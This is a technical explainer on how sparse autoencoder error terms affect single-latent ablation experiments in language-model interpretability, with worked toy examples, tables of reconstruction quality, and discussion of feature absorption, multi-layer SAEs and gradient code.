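# The sparse autoencoder error term when single latents are ablated: how to treat it and what its causal effect shows

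## What the error term is and how a latent is ablated

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few learned directions. Many of these directions correspond to something people can describe in words, such as plural nouns or text about nursing. The sum never matches the original exactly, and the difference is the error term. To ablate a direction, researchers switch it off and measure how the model's output changes. The measured effect depends on what value they give the error term while the direction is off.

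### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model's state is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, called the activation vector and written x.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the usual picture of how these vectors arise. A shared channel, the residual stream, runs through the whole model. It starts as the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), and each layer adds to it twice, once from attention and once from the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention combines information from different token positions, so the position before a verb can draw on a subject several words back. The MLP computes on one position at a time. Both take the residual stream as input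 and add their output back to it, so any later part of the model can use what any earlier part contributed. Researchers train SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs, and the residual stream itself.

### The autoencoder and what it leaves over

A standard example is the set of SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. An encoder turns x into a long list of activations f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

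$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E(x - b) + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j f_j v_j + b$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each unit j of the list is a latent. It has an activation f_j, which is zero or positive, and a decoder vector v_j of length one, which is the direction that the latent adds to the sum. The vector b is a constant bias. These SAEs have 64 times as many latents as x has entries, or 32,768 latents for an activation of 512 numbers. The word "feature" is often used to mean "latent", but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) usefully distinguish the two in *Gemma Scope 2*. They define a feature as a property that the language model itself represents, and a latent as a unit of the SAE that may or may not correspond to a feature.

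Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with total latent activation and so pushes most latents to zero on each token. Marks and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and trained on about two billion tokens. On the residual stream after layer 3, an average of 68 latents were active per token.

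The error term is whatever the reconstruction lacks, e = x − x̂. Rearranged, that gives the identity on which everything else depends:

$$x = \sum_j f_j v_j + b + e$$

The equation holds exactly, however good or bad the SAE is, because e is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal. Researchers can therefore replace x inside the running model with the right-hand side, a step known as splicing, without changing the output. They can then change each f_j, or e, separately.

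### Why the error is never zero

Suppose that x lies exactly along one decoder vector, so that x = a·v_j for some positive a, and that the bias is zero. The dictionary could reproduce x perfectly, but the training loss, (a − f)² + λf, is smallest at f = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.1, the latent's activation f is 1.95 when a is 2, 0.15 when a is 0.2, and zero when a is below 0.05. The missing part goes into e and points along v_j. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the L1 penalty and largely removes it by splitting the encoder in two. One part determines which latents are active, the other estimates how strongly they are active, and only the first part is penalized.

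Many later SAEs penalise the number of active latents instead of their size, or fix that number, and shrinkage has largely disappeared from them. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found almost none in Gemma Scope, the suite of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. The error remains because an SAE limited to a few dozen latents per token leaves out whatever those latents cannot express, and because a dictionary of fixed size has no latent for some of what the model represents. McDougall and colleagues list quantifying how much an SAE misses in this way as an open problem, given that wider SAEs capture features that narrower ones lack completely.

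The unexplained variance, Var(x − x̂) / Var(x), is the share of the activation's variance that lies in the error term. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured it for Llama Scope, a public suite of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 16, an SAE with about 32,000 latents left 0.37 of the variance unexplained, and one with about 128,000 left 0.32. Quadrupling the number of latents, with roughly the same number active, thus removed about a seventh of the error. Specialising SAEs to a single domain of text can also reduce the error. The specialised SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* explained some 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope at every level of sparsity.

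### Ablation and the indirect effect

Ablating a quantity inside a model means overwriting its value and then running the rest of the model. Zero ablation sets the quantity to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset. Li and Subramani point out that zero is an arbitrary value for most parts of a network, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for an attention head or a neuron. They ran their experiments with both methods. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs, and at between 0.80 and 0.86 for neurons in their main setting, so the choice of method changed individual numbers but did not overturn the findings.

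Setting a latent to zero is more natural, because a latent is off on most tokens and later layers ordinarily receive zero from it. The error term is a whole vector and is practically never zero on real text, so setting it to zero puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use.

Measuring the effect of an ablation takes a number computed from the model's output, the output metric m. Verb agreement supplies a convenient one, and Marks and colleagues use it in their first experiments. Take the prompt "The teacher", after which the model should favour "has", and the prompt "The teachers", after which it should favour "have". Let the metric be

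$$m = \log P(\text{have}) - \log P(\text{has})$$

which is negative when the model prefers the singular verb and positive when it prefers the plural. The indirect effect of some internal quantity a is the change in m when a alone takes the value it has on the other prompt:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(\text{“The teacher”} \mid a = a_{\text{teachers}}) - m(\text{“The teacher”})$$

For example, suppose that after "The teacher" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.10 and "have" 0.01, so m = log(0.1) = −2.30. Suppose also that setting one latent to its value from "The teachers" and recomputing everything downstream changes the probabilities to 0.06 and 0.03. Then m rises to log(0.5) = −0.69, and the indirect effect is +1.61. The change multiplies the odds of "have" over "has" by five. When there is no second prompt to supply a value, Marks and colleagues set a to zero, and the indirect effect is m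 with the ablation minus m without it. The same formula applies to a neuron, a latent, or the whole error vector.

An exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every latent at every token position. Attribution patching avoids these runs by estimating the effect as the gradient of m with respect to a, multiplied by the change in a. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for both latents and error terms, except in the MLP of layer 0 and the early residual stream, where it was too small. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values of a, which takes more compute but corrects most of the problem.

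### How large the errors are

Marks and colleagues report the quality of each of their Pythia-70M SAEs. The paper appeared at a conference in 2025, but the work dates from 2024 and the SAEs are of an early type, with the plain L1 penalty described above. Each cell in the table below gives the variance explained (one minus the unexplained variance), the loss increase, and the percentage of loss recovered, in that order. Loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The loss increase is how much the loss rises when the model runs on the reconstruction alone, without e.

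| Layer | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92%, 0.24, 97% | 97%, 0.10, 99% | 92%, 0.02, 99% |
| 1 | 85%, 0.45, 95% | 85%, 0.06, 95% | 87%, 0.03, 94% |
| 2 | 96%, 0.55, 94% | 99%, 0.11, 88% | 90%, 0.05, 93% |
| 3 | 96%, 0.58, 95% | 88%, 0.12, 94% | 89%, 0.03, 93% |
| 4 | 88%, 0.48, 95% | 92%, 0.14, 90% | 83%, 0.01, 95% |
| 5 | 90%, 0.55, 92% | 96%, 0.15, 97% | 89%, 0.02, 93% |

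Variance explained is a poor guide to how much the loss increases. The SAE on the residual stream after layer 3 explains 96% of the variance, tied for the best at that site, but has the largest loss increase in the table. That increase, 0.58, lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 1.8. The attention SAE at layer 4 explains the least variance, 83%, but barely increases the loss. In the MLP at layer 2, the error holds only 1% of the variance, yet the loss recovered is the lowest in the table.

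In larger and newer models, too, SAEs that explain similar amounts of variance can differ in their effect on the loss. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. The extra latents hardly changed the variance explained but generally brought the loss closer to the original model's. In Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues found roughly comparable unexplained variance at all three kinds of site but consistently larger loss increases on the residual stream. This is expected because a residual stream reconstruction replaces everything the earlier layers have passed forward, while an MLP reconstruction replaces a single contribution to that stream.

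The percentage of loss recovered looks far more reassuring than the loss increases do. It is defined as

$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with reconstruction} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with } x \text{ set to zero} - \text{original loss}}$$

and the trouble is in the denominator. At layer 3 of the residual stream, the reconstruction costs 0.58 and the score is 95%, so 0.58 must be about 5% of the damage done by setting x to zero. That damage is then somewhere around 12. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of Pythia's vocabulary, would have a loss of only 10.8. The SAE gets its 95% by comparison with a model that predicts worse than blind guessing, because zeroing the residual stream halfway up wipes out everything the model had computed about the text. The denominator also varies from site to site, and the score hides the variation. Five SAEs in the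 table have a score of 95%, and their loss increases run from 0.01 to 0.58.

Scores on this measure are usually high. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists a loss recovered of 0.995 for an SAE with a training budget of 5 million and 0.997 for one with 500 million, though both use more than 1,700 active latents per token and should reconstruct well. The measure is also distorted because loss gets harder to reduce as it falls. A half-unit increase in loss represents much more training for a strong model than for a weak one, but both count the same in the percentage.

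More recently, Li and Subramani used Gemma Scope SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, choosing the SAE at each layer with close to 100 active latents per token. On their task prompts, the unexplained variance ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. Shrinkage probably doesn't explain the large error at layer 22, because Gemma Scope SAEs hardly shrink their latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports unexplained variance of similar size for Llama Scope SAEs, between 0.32 and 0.42 across the layers and widths it lists.

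Unexplained variance can also mislead because a few very large activations can dominate the variance, as that paper's title indicates. The paper reports a value of 1.02 for an SAE from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite for the Qwen models, at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B when the evaluation includes all high-norm activations. Taken literally, this means the SAE does worse there than always predicting the average activation.

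Each latent contributes one term, f_j·v_j, to a sum whose last term is the error, e. The error may be small or may account for half the variance, and its size is a poor guide to how much the model's output depends on it. Setting f_j to zero removes f_j·v_j from the sum but doesn't determine what e should be, since e was computed by subtracting the reconstruction from an activation that the ablated model no longer has. The experimenter can keep the old value of e, set it to zero, or recompute it from the new activation.

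## Holding the error fixed, dropping it or recomputing it

The three choices can give different effects for the same latent, as a small example shows. Suppose an SAE is applied at one site, where the activation is x = (3, 2, 1). Two latents are active: latent 1 has decoder vector v_1 = (1, 0, 0) and activation 2.5, and latent 2 has v_2 = (0, 1, 0) and activation 2. With a bias of zero, the reconstruction is (2.5, 2, 0) and the error term is e = (0.5, 0, 1). The SAE reconstructs the second entry exactly, underestimates the first, and misses the third because neither decoder vector has a component there.

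Let the rest of the model be a single formula, which also serves as the output metric:

$$m(x) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_3 - 2)$$

The output is positive only when the first and third entries add up to more than 2. This threshold represents the many nonlinear steps between a real activation and a real output, and most of what follows depends on it. The second entry has no influence on m, so latent 2 is a useful control, and any method that gives it an effect is flawed.

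| Run | Vector passed to the rest of the model | m |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 2, 1) | 2 |
| Reconstruction alone | (2.5, 2, 0) | 0.5 |
| Latent 1 off, error held fixed | (0.5, 2, 1) | 0 |
| Latent 1 off, error dropped | (0, 2, 0) | 0 |
| Latent 2 off, error held fixed | (3, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Latent 2 off, error dropped | (2.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

### Holding the error fixed

To hold the error fixed, the experimenter computes e once from the original activation, sets f_j to zero, and adds the same e back:

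$$\hat{x} - f_j v_j + e = x - f_j v_j$$

The error cancels out of the right-hand side, so ablating latent j only requires encoding x, reading off f_j, and subtracting f_j·v_j from the activation. For latent 1 this gives (0.5, 2, 1), and m falls from 2 to 0, an effect of −2. For latent 2 the effect is 0, as it should be.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ablated latents by this subtraction. They trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a one-layer model with 512 neurons and used a dictionary of 4,096 latents for their main analysis. For each latent, they subtracted its activation times its direction at every token of a passage, completed the run, and recorded how the log-likelihood of each token changed. In one example, removing a latent that fires on Arabic script made every Arabic token less likely and a full stop more likely. The procedure has no separate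 step for the error, but it holds the error fixed because whatever the SAE missed is still in x.

Later work includes the error explicitly. Marks and colleagues treat each latent and each error term as separate nodes of the computation, so setting a latent to zero leaves the error at that site unchanged. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) do the same in *A is for Absorption*. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that list words with their first letters and end on an unfinished line such as "dog has the first letter:". At the token for the last word, they inserted a Gemma Scope SAE together with its error term, so the baseline is the model's actual behaviour. They then set one latent at a time to zero, restoring each before moving to the next, and recalculated their metric each time. The metric is the logit of the correct letter (the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores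 to probabilities) minus the mean logit of the 25 wrong ones.

The sign convention for effects varies, even within one paper. The algorithm in Chanin and colleagues' paper subtracts the new metric from the baseline, so a helpful latent has a positive effect. Earlier in that paper, a negative effect means that the intervention lowers the metric, as it does for the indirect effect that Marks and colleagues define. In the worked example, effects are always the new value minus the baseline.

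An ablation with the error held fixed measures how much the model's output on this input depends on one latent's contribution, with the rest of the activation unchanged, including the unexplained part. That is usually what people want to know when they ask what a latent does. The method assumes that e would have been the same had the latent been off, which isn't guaranteed. The vector (0.5, 2, 1) combines one input's error with a set of latents that may never occur alongside it on real text. In the one-layer model, the neurons' activations come straight out of a ReLU and so can't be negative, but subtracting f_j·v_j can push some of them below zero. The intervention is still informative, but it gives the model a state that it might never produce by itself.

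### Dropping the error, and the choice of baseline

If the experimenter drops the error, the model runs on x̂ − f_j v_j. For latent 1 that is (0, 2, 0), and m is 0. The effect depends on the baseline. It is −0.5 relative to the run on the reconstruction alone, where m is 0.5, and −2 relative to the original run, where m is 2.

The second number mixes two changes, because the ablated run differs from the original run in both the latent and the error. Adding and subtracting m(x̂) separates them:

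$$m(\hat{x} - f_j v_j) - m(x) = \big[m(\hat{x} - f_j v_j) - m(\hat{x})\big] + \big[m(\hat{x}) - m(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the latent within the reconstruction, and the second is the effect of dropping the error. In the example, −2 = −0.5 + (−1.5), so three quarters of the apparent effect of latent 1 comes from dropping the error.

The second bracket doesn't contain j, so on a given input the original baseline adds the same −1.5 to every latent's effect. Latent 2, which cannot influence m, gets an effect of −1.5, as does every latent that is already off. A latent whose removal raised m by 1.5 would appear to do nothing. This constant shift preserves the order of the latents from most negative to most positive, but it can change their order by absolute size and makes comparisons between inputs, or between SAEs with different errors, unreliable. When the error is dropped,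 effects have to be measured against the reconstruction run.

Holding the error fixed also gave the right answer of −2 for latent 1, despite using the wrong baseline. The results agree only because both ablated runs hit the floor at zero.

The split also depends on the order in which the two things are removed. Suppose the experimenter removes the latent first and the error second:

$$m(\hat{x} - f_j v_j) - m(x) = \big[m(x - f_j v_j) - m(x)\big] + \big[m(\hat{x} - f_j v_j) - m(x - f_j v_j)\big]$$

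Now the same total divides as −2 = −2 + 0, and the error seems to have no effect. Both divisions are arithmetically correct. Latent 1 and the error together push x₁ + x₃ over the threshold, and removing either one leaves m at or near zero. Most of the output therefore depends on both, and its loss is attributed to whichever is removed first. The 1.5 that moves between the two columns is the interaction between the latent and the error.

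If m had no threshold and were simply x₁ + x₃ − 2, the effect of latent 1 would be −2.5 whether the error was held fixed or dropped, provided the baseline for the dropped case was the reconstruction. For any linear metric with gradient g, removing f_j·v_j changes the output by −f_j(g·v_j), whatever else is in the activation, so the two treatments disagree only when the metric is nonlinear. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a latent's influence on the logits is approximately linear, so the treatment of the error should make little difference to them. This may not carry over to deep models, which have many nonlinear layers after the ablated site.

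Attribution patching with only the plain gradient can fail to distinguish the treatments. In the example, the gradient of m is (1, 0, 1) at both x and x̂, so the estimate is −2.5 in either case, although the exact effects are −2 and −0.5.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), by an independent researcher, presents a method for auditing SAEs that drops the error. The audit checks whether a latent that appears to match a concept, because its decoder vector points in about the right direction, also has a causal effect. In the test on GPT-2-small, the audit encodes the residual stream entering a middle layer, sets the matched latent to zero, decodes, and passes the result to the rest of the model in place of the activation, without adding the error back. The baseline seems to be the reconstruction with every latent intact, since a latent that never fires scores exactly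 zero, which could hardly happen if the baseline were the original model.

The score, ablation specificity, is how far the ablation lowers the outputs tied to the concept, divided by the average movement of the outputs tied to other concepts. A ratio near 1 means the ablation affects the latent's own concept no more than the others. Of 83 concepts, seven had a latent that matched closely enough to test, and one of those latents never fired when its concept was present. The median specificity of the seven was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34, which is compatible with anything from no specific effect to a fairly strong one. The test was small and covered only one SAE at one layer.

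Dropping the error suits this purpose reasonably well, because Bal is auditing the dictionary. An effect measured inside the reconstruction shows how much one latent contributes to what the dictionary can do without the error term, but much less about the original model. If the reconstruction alone supports only a little of a behaviour, there is little left for an ablation to remove, as with the 0.5 that remains of the original 2 in the example.

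The error can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token. Dropping the error would therefore remove up to 35% of the variance, but the effect on the model's behaviour has to be measured separately.

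### Recomputing the error

"Recomputing the error" can mean two quite different things, one of which is a bug.

In the first sense, the experimenter ablates the latent and then takes the error as whatever separates the original activation from the ablated reconstruction:

$$e' = x - (\hat{x} - f_j v_j) = e + f_j v_j$$

The new error absorbs the contribution that the ablation removed, and adding it back restores the activation:

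$$(\hat{x} - f_j v_j) + e' = x$$

For latent 1, the ablated reconstruction is (0, 2, 0) and the recomputed error is (3, 0, 1). They sum to the original activation, (3, 2, 1), so the effect is 0. The same would be true of latent 2 and of any latent in any SAE on any input.

The mistake is easy to make in code. A natural way to write the splicing step is a function that encodes the activation, lets the user edit the latents, decodes them, and adds the difference between the incoming activation and the decoder's output. Without edits, this function passes the usual check that splicing leaves the model's output unchanged. It also passes with edits, which should be a warning that the recomputed error is cancelling them. The fix is to compute e from the unedited latents and store it before changing anything.

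The same cancellation can affect gradients without any ablation. If the software recalculates e as a function of f_j while differentiating, f_j·v_j contributes +v_j to the derivative and the error contributes −v_j, so the gradient with respect to every latent is zero. To avoid this, the experimenter has to make the software treat e as a constant.

A column of exact zeros for clearly active latents is a sign that the error was recomputed after the ablation. Chanin and colleagues do not say in their algorithm when they compute the error, but they report effects larger than 6 for some latents, so their code cannot contain this mistake.

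In the second sense, the experimenter ablates the latent with the error held fixed, then runs the encoder again on the ablated activation. This gives new latents, a new reconstruction and a new error. Suppose the encoder computes latent 1 as 0.5·x₁ + x₃. On the original activation this gives 0.5·3 + 1 = 2.5, as before. On the ablated activation, (0.5, 2, 1), it gives 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so the ablated latent is active again at half its original strength.

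The ablation is still in force. If the encoder still gives 2 for latent 2, the new reconstruction is (1.25, 2, 0) and the new error is (−0.75, 0, 1), which add up to the same ablated vector, (0.5, 2, 1). The rest of the model gets the same input, so m is still 0 and the effect is still −2. Encoding again only divides the same vector differently between latents and error. It is a mistake to read the 1.25 as evidence that the ablation failed, or to have a program subtract again to make the latent zero after each encoding.

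How far a latent returns depends on how well its encoder and decoder line up. Write w_j for latent j's row of encoder weights. An active latent in a ReLU autoencoder equals w_j·x plus a constant, and subtracting f_j·v_j lowers that by f_j(w_j·v_j). So its activation after encoding again is

$$f_j' = f_j \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - w_j \cdot v_j)$$

The latent stays off only if w_j·v_j is at least 1. In the example it is 0.5, so the latent returns at half strength. SAEs that cut off weak activations, or keep only the k largest, may suppress a weak return that a plain ReLU would keep. Training doesn't force the encoder and decoder weights to match, and Bricken and colleagues deliberately let them differ. They found that latents with similar decoder vectors had encoder vectors tilted away from one another, apparently to reduce false activation between neighbours.

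The returning activation comes from the error. The encoder for latent 1 gives 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 on e = (0.5, 0, 1), which is the full returned value, and zero on the ablated reconstruction without the error, (0, 2, 0). Most of the returned value comes from the third entry of e, which the latent responds to but doesn't reconstruct, because that entry lies entirely outside its decoder direction.

If a program repeats the ablation until the latent stays at zero on re-encoding, it subtracts 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.625 and so on, for a total of 5. This lowers the first entry from 3 to −2, where 0.5·x₁ + x₃ is zero. The total change is twice as large as the change from ablating the latent once. It is equivalent to keeping the original error and setting the latent to −2.5, a value the ReLU could never output.

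Researchers do set latents to negative values, but as a deliberate test. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on errors in code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero. When they set it to −5 times its maximum activation on a prompt with a misspelled variable, the model predicted the output that correct code would have produced. This is good evidence that the direction can influence how the model handles bugs, but weaker evidence about how much the latent normally contributes, because its activation never falls below zero in ordinary use.

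Encoding again at the ablated site shows whether the SAE's latent would still fire on what is left. It does not help measure the effect of the ablation on the output, and none of the ablation procedures described above includes it. If there is another SAE at a later layer, that SAE does have to encode whatever the ablated run produces there.

### What remains along the latent's direction

After latent 1 is off, the first entry of the activation is 0.5, not zero. The remaining 0.5 is the part of the error that lies along v_1. In general, since v_j has length one, the amount left along it when the error is held fixed is

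$$(x - f_j v_j) \cdot v_j = \sum_{k \neq j} f_k \,(v_k \cdot v_j) + b \cdot v_j + e \cdot v_j$$

The other latents contribute if their decoder vectors overlap with v_j, which is common in a dictionary with many more vectors than dimensions. The bias may also contribute. In the example neither does, so the entire contribution comes from the error.

Shrinkage is one reason to expect e·v_j to be positive. The derivative of the squared reconstruction error with respect to f_j is −2(e·v_j), so the error has no component along v_j only when f_j already minimizes the squared error given the other latents. Here f_1 is too low, since raising it from 2.5 to 3 would reduce the squared error from 1.25 to 1.

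Bal tested how far trained SAEs are from that condition, using a toy model with eight-dimensional activations. He trained one SAE with an L1 penalty and another that keeps the four largest activations, froze which latents were active, and adjusted only their sizes to reduce the reconstruction error. In the L1 SAE, this removed 91% of the error and raised the activations by 22.5% on average, as shrinkage predicts. In the other SAE, it removed 65% of the error but barely changed the average activation (−0.05%). Some latents were therefore too strong and others too weak, so an ablation in that SAE could leave a positive or a negative remainder along the latent's direction. These percentages shouldn't be carried over to language models. About four active vectors span half of an eight-dimensional space, so a large part of any error would lie along them by chance. With a hundred active vectors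 in several thousand dimensions, far less of the error would lie along them by chance.

To remove the direction itself, the experimenter can project it out, replacing x with x − (x·v_j)v_j. In the example this gives (0, 2, 1). The projection takes away everything along v_1, whether it came from latent 1, from another latent, or from the error. With the metric used so far the difference doesn't show, because m is already at its floor after the ordinary ablation. It shows with a second metric that responds to the first entry only up to a limit:

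$$m'(x) = \min(x_1,\; 0.5)$$

Such a metric is a crude model of a later layer that uses a signal only up to a certain amount. It depends only on the first entry.

| Intervention | Change in m | Change in m′ |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 off, error held fixed | −2 | 0 |
| Latent 1 off, error dropped (against the reconstruction) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Direction v_1 projected out of x | −2 | −0.5 |

With the error held fixed, ablating latent 1 has no effect on m′, even though m′ depends on the direction that latent 1 represents. The 0.5 left in the error is enough to meet the threshold. The projection reduces m′ to zero. Dropping the error also shows the whole effect here, although on m it showed only a quarter of the effect that holding the error fixed did. Neither holding the error fixed nor dropping it is reliably the more cautious treatment, because the error can supply what a threshold requires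 for the latent to matter, or it can replace the latent's contribution after ablation.

Projection removes too much to be a better ablation of a latent. When another latent's decoder vector overlaps with v_j, projection also removes part of that latent's contribution, so the result overstates latent j's effect. Projection measures whether the output depends on the direction v_j at all. If projection has an effect and ordinary ablation has none, the model is using something along v_j that latent j doesn't account for.

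### When a small effect is misleading

A small effect with the error held fixed shows that the model didn't need this latent's contribution on this input. The model may still use the concept, because the concept can also be represented elsewhere. The example with m′ shows one such place, and experiments have found several others.

Chanin and colleagues found a latent at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that seems to represent words starting with S. It classifies these words with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", so ablating it there would have no effect. The model still gives S as the word's first letter. A different latent, which fires on variants of "short", turned out to carry the first-letter information. Its ablation effect was above 6, while every other latent's was well below 0.5.

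They then checked which part of this second latent mattered. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) gave them a direction for "starts with S", and the latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with it. They removed the component along this direction from the decoder vector and repeated the ablation, which now left that component in the activation and removed only the rest of the latent's contribution. The large effect disappeared, so the small component along the probe direction must account for it. That component could be enough because the latent fires about five times as strongly as the main "starts with S" latent.

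The paper calls this feature absorption. A specific latent takes over part of a more general one, and the general latent does not activate where it otherwise would. This lets the SAE use one fewer active latent, and the paper reports absorption in every language model SAE tested. For interpreting ablations, this means that a concept can be missing from the latent named after it and present in a latent whose label doesn't suggest it.

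An ablation can also come after the information has moved to another token. Around layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention copies the first letter from the word's token to the final token, where the model uses it, so ablating latents at the word's token after that has little effect. Chanin and colleagues therefore restricted their measurements to layers 0 to 17, although they believe absorption continues in later layers.

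Trying to change a concept shows more directly how much one latent controls. The same group tried to make the model name a wrong letter by zeroing the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual activation. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the edit replaced the letter to a substantial degree on average, but it succeeded completely on some tokens and changed nothing on others. The experiment does not identify why. Absorbing latents are an obvious possible cause, and so is a copy of the true letter in the error, which the edit would have left in place.

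Bal's toy model learns to compress and then restore artificial features, so the concepts in its activations are known by construction, whereas in a language model nobody can be certain of them. Two of the features, 1 and 8, ended up pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE learned a single latent for the axis they share. The latent's direction matches feature 8 almost perfectly apart from the sign (absolute cosine similarity 0.9997), but it fires only for feature 1. Ablating it when feature 8 is present has exactly zero effect. Setting it to a negative value raises feature 8 in the output, and changes it 310 times as much as it changes the other features. So ablation shows no effect along a direction that the model certainly uses. This happened for two of the 22 features in the better of the two SAEs tested, in a single training run, so the rate is a weak estimate, but the mechanism doesn't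 depend on anything specific to the toy model beyond the two opposite features.

A simple calculation narrows down the explanations before any more ablations. As an alternative to their ablation test, Chanin and colleagues suggest calculating the share of the activation's component along a probe direction d that each latent supplies, f_j(v_j·d)/(x·d). The same calculation gives the error's share, (e·d)/(x·d), and the shares of all the latents, the bias and the error add up to one. In the example, with v_1 as the direction, latent 1 supplies 2.5/3, or 83%, and the error supplies 17%. When the error's share is that large, we can conclude very little from a small effect of ablating the latent, because the later layers may need no more than the 17%, as is the case for m′.

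## When several layers have autoencoders

The examples so far had one SAE at one site. Researchers who want to follow a computation through a model attach SAEs at many sites, as Marks and colleagues did at every layer of Pythia-70M, and each site has its own error term. Ablating a latent at an early site changes the activations at all later sites. For each later error, the experimenter can either keep the value from the clean run (the run with nothing ablated) or recompute it from the changed activation.

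### Recomputed and frozen errors

Suppose a model has an early SAE and a later one. In the clean run, the activation at the later site is (4, 2). The later SAE has two latents. The first reproduces the first entry exactly, and the second reproduces half of the second entry, so the reconstruction is (4, 1) and the error is (0, 1). The rest of the model adds the two entries, so the output metric is 6.

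Ablating one early latent lowers the later activation to (3, 0.5). The later SAE reconstructs this as (3, 0.25).

| Later error | Vector passed on from the later site | Metric | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | (4, 1) + (0, 1) = (4, 2) | 6 | |
| Recomputed | (3, 0.25) + (0, 0.25) = (3, 0.5) | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Frozen at its clean value | (3, 0.25) + (0, 1) = (3, 1.25) | 4.25 | −1.75 |

Recomputing the error makes the later SAE's reconstruction and error add up to whatever activation arrived, so the later SAE has no effect on the run. Subtracting the early latent's contribution in the original model, without the later SAE, would give the same −2.5.

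Recomputing the error at the ablated site cancelled the edit. This does not happen at the later site, because there is no edit there to cancel. The error there is computed from the activation that arrives in the ablated run, which already contains the effects of the ablation. If the experimenter also ablates latents at the later site, they have to compute the error there before that edit, as in the single-site case.

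With a frozen error, only part of the change gets through. Write Δ for a difference between the ablated run and the clean run. The change in the later activation splits into two parts:

$$\Delta x = \Delta \hat{x} + \Delta e$$

A recomputed error passes on both Δx̂ and Δe, while a frozen error passes on only Δx̂, the part that the later latents capture. In the example, Δx̂ is (−1, −0.75) and Δe is (0, −0.75), so freezing the error leaves out the early latent's −0.75 influence on the output through the later error.

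The frozen run is a valid way to measure how much of the early latent's effect the later latents account for, but it doesn't measure the latent's effect on the model. The two measurements can differ greatly even when the errors are small on average, because the difference depends on how much of this particular change falls into the error.

Freezing the error also restores information that the ablation removed. Suppose the ablation had reduced the later activation to (0, 0). The true effect would be −6. With the clean error added back, the vector passed on would be (0, 1) and the effect would be −5, because the error contains information from the clean run that the ablated run did not compute. Clean errors at later sites may contain more of the model's final answer.

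The frozen number can also overstate the effect, however, so it is not a lower bound. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero when its value falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Suppose a later latent with a threshold of 1 copies an entry exactly, and an early ablation lowers that entry from 1.05 to 0.95. The latent drops from 1.05 to 0, so with the error frozen at zero the entry falls by 1.05, although in the original model it falls by only 0.1. A recomputed error of 0.95 would have made up the difference.

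The choice matters most when the SAEs are on the residual stream, because everything an early latent does to the output has to pass through every later residual site, at some token position. In a 26-layer model, a latent at layer 5 has 20 more sites ahead of it. If each SAE passed on 90% of the change and nothing else happened in between, about 12% (0.9²⁰) would reach the end. The real loss is probably smaller, because the change leaves each SAE as a combination of decoder directions, which the next SAE may pass on more fully, and because each layer adds new changes. When the SAEs are on MLP outputs, a frozen error blocks only part of that MLP's response, and the rest of the change bypasses it along the residual stream.

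### The same choice in gradient code

Attribution patching involves the same choice. How the code treats the error when backpropagating gradients determines which convention the estimates follow, so a line of code can set the convention unintentionally.

Marks and colleagues set out the problem in an appendix. Call the activation that arrives at a site x_in and the one that leaves it x_out. The obvious code is

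$$x_{\text{out}} = \hat{x} + (x_{\text{in}} - \hat{x})$$

The forward pass gives the right values, but the gradients through the two copies of the reconstruction cancel in the backward pass, as in the single-site case, so every latent at the site gets a gradient of zero.

The repair is a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant in the backward pass while leaving its value alone:

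$$x_{\text{out}} = \hat{x} + \mathrm{stopgrad}(x_{\text{in}} - \hat{x})$$

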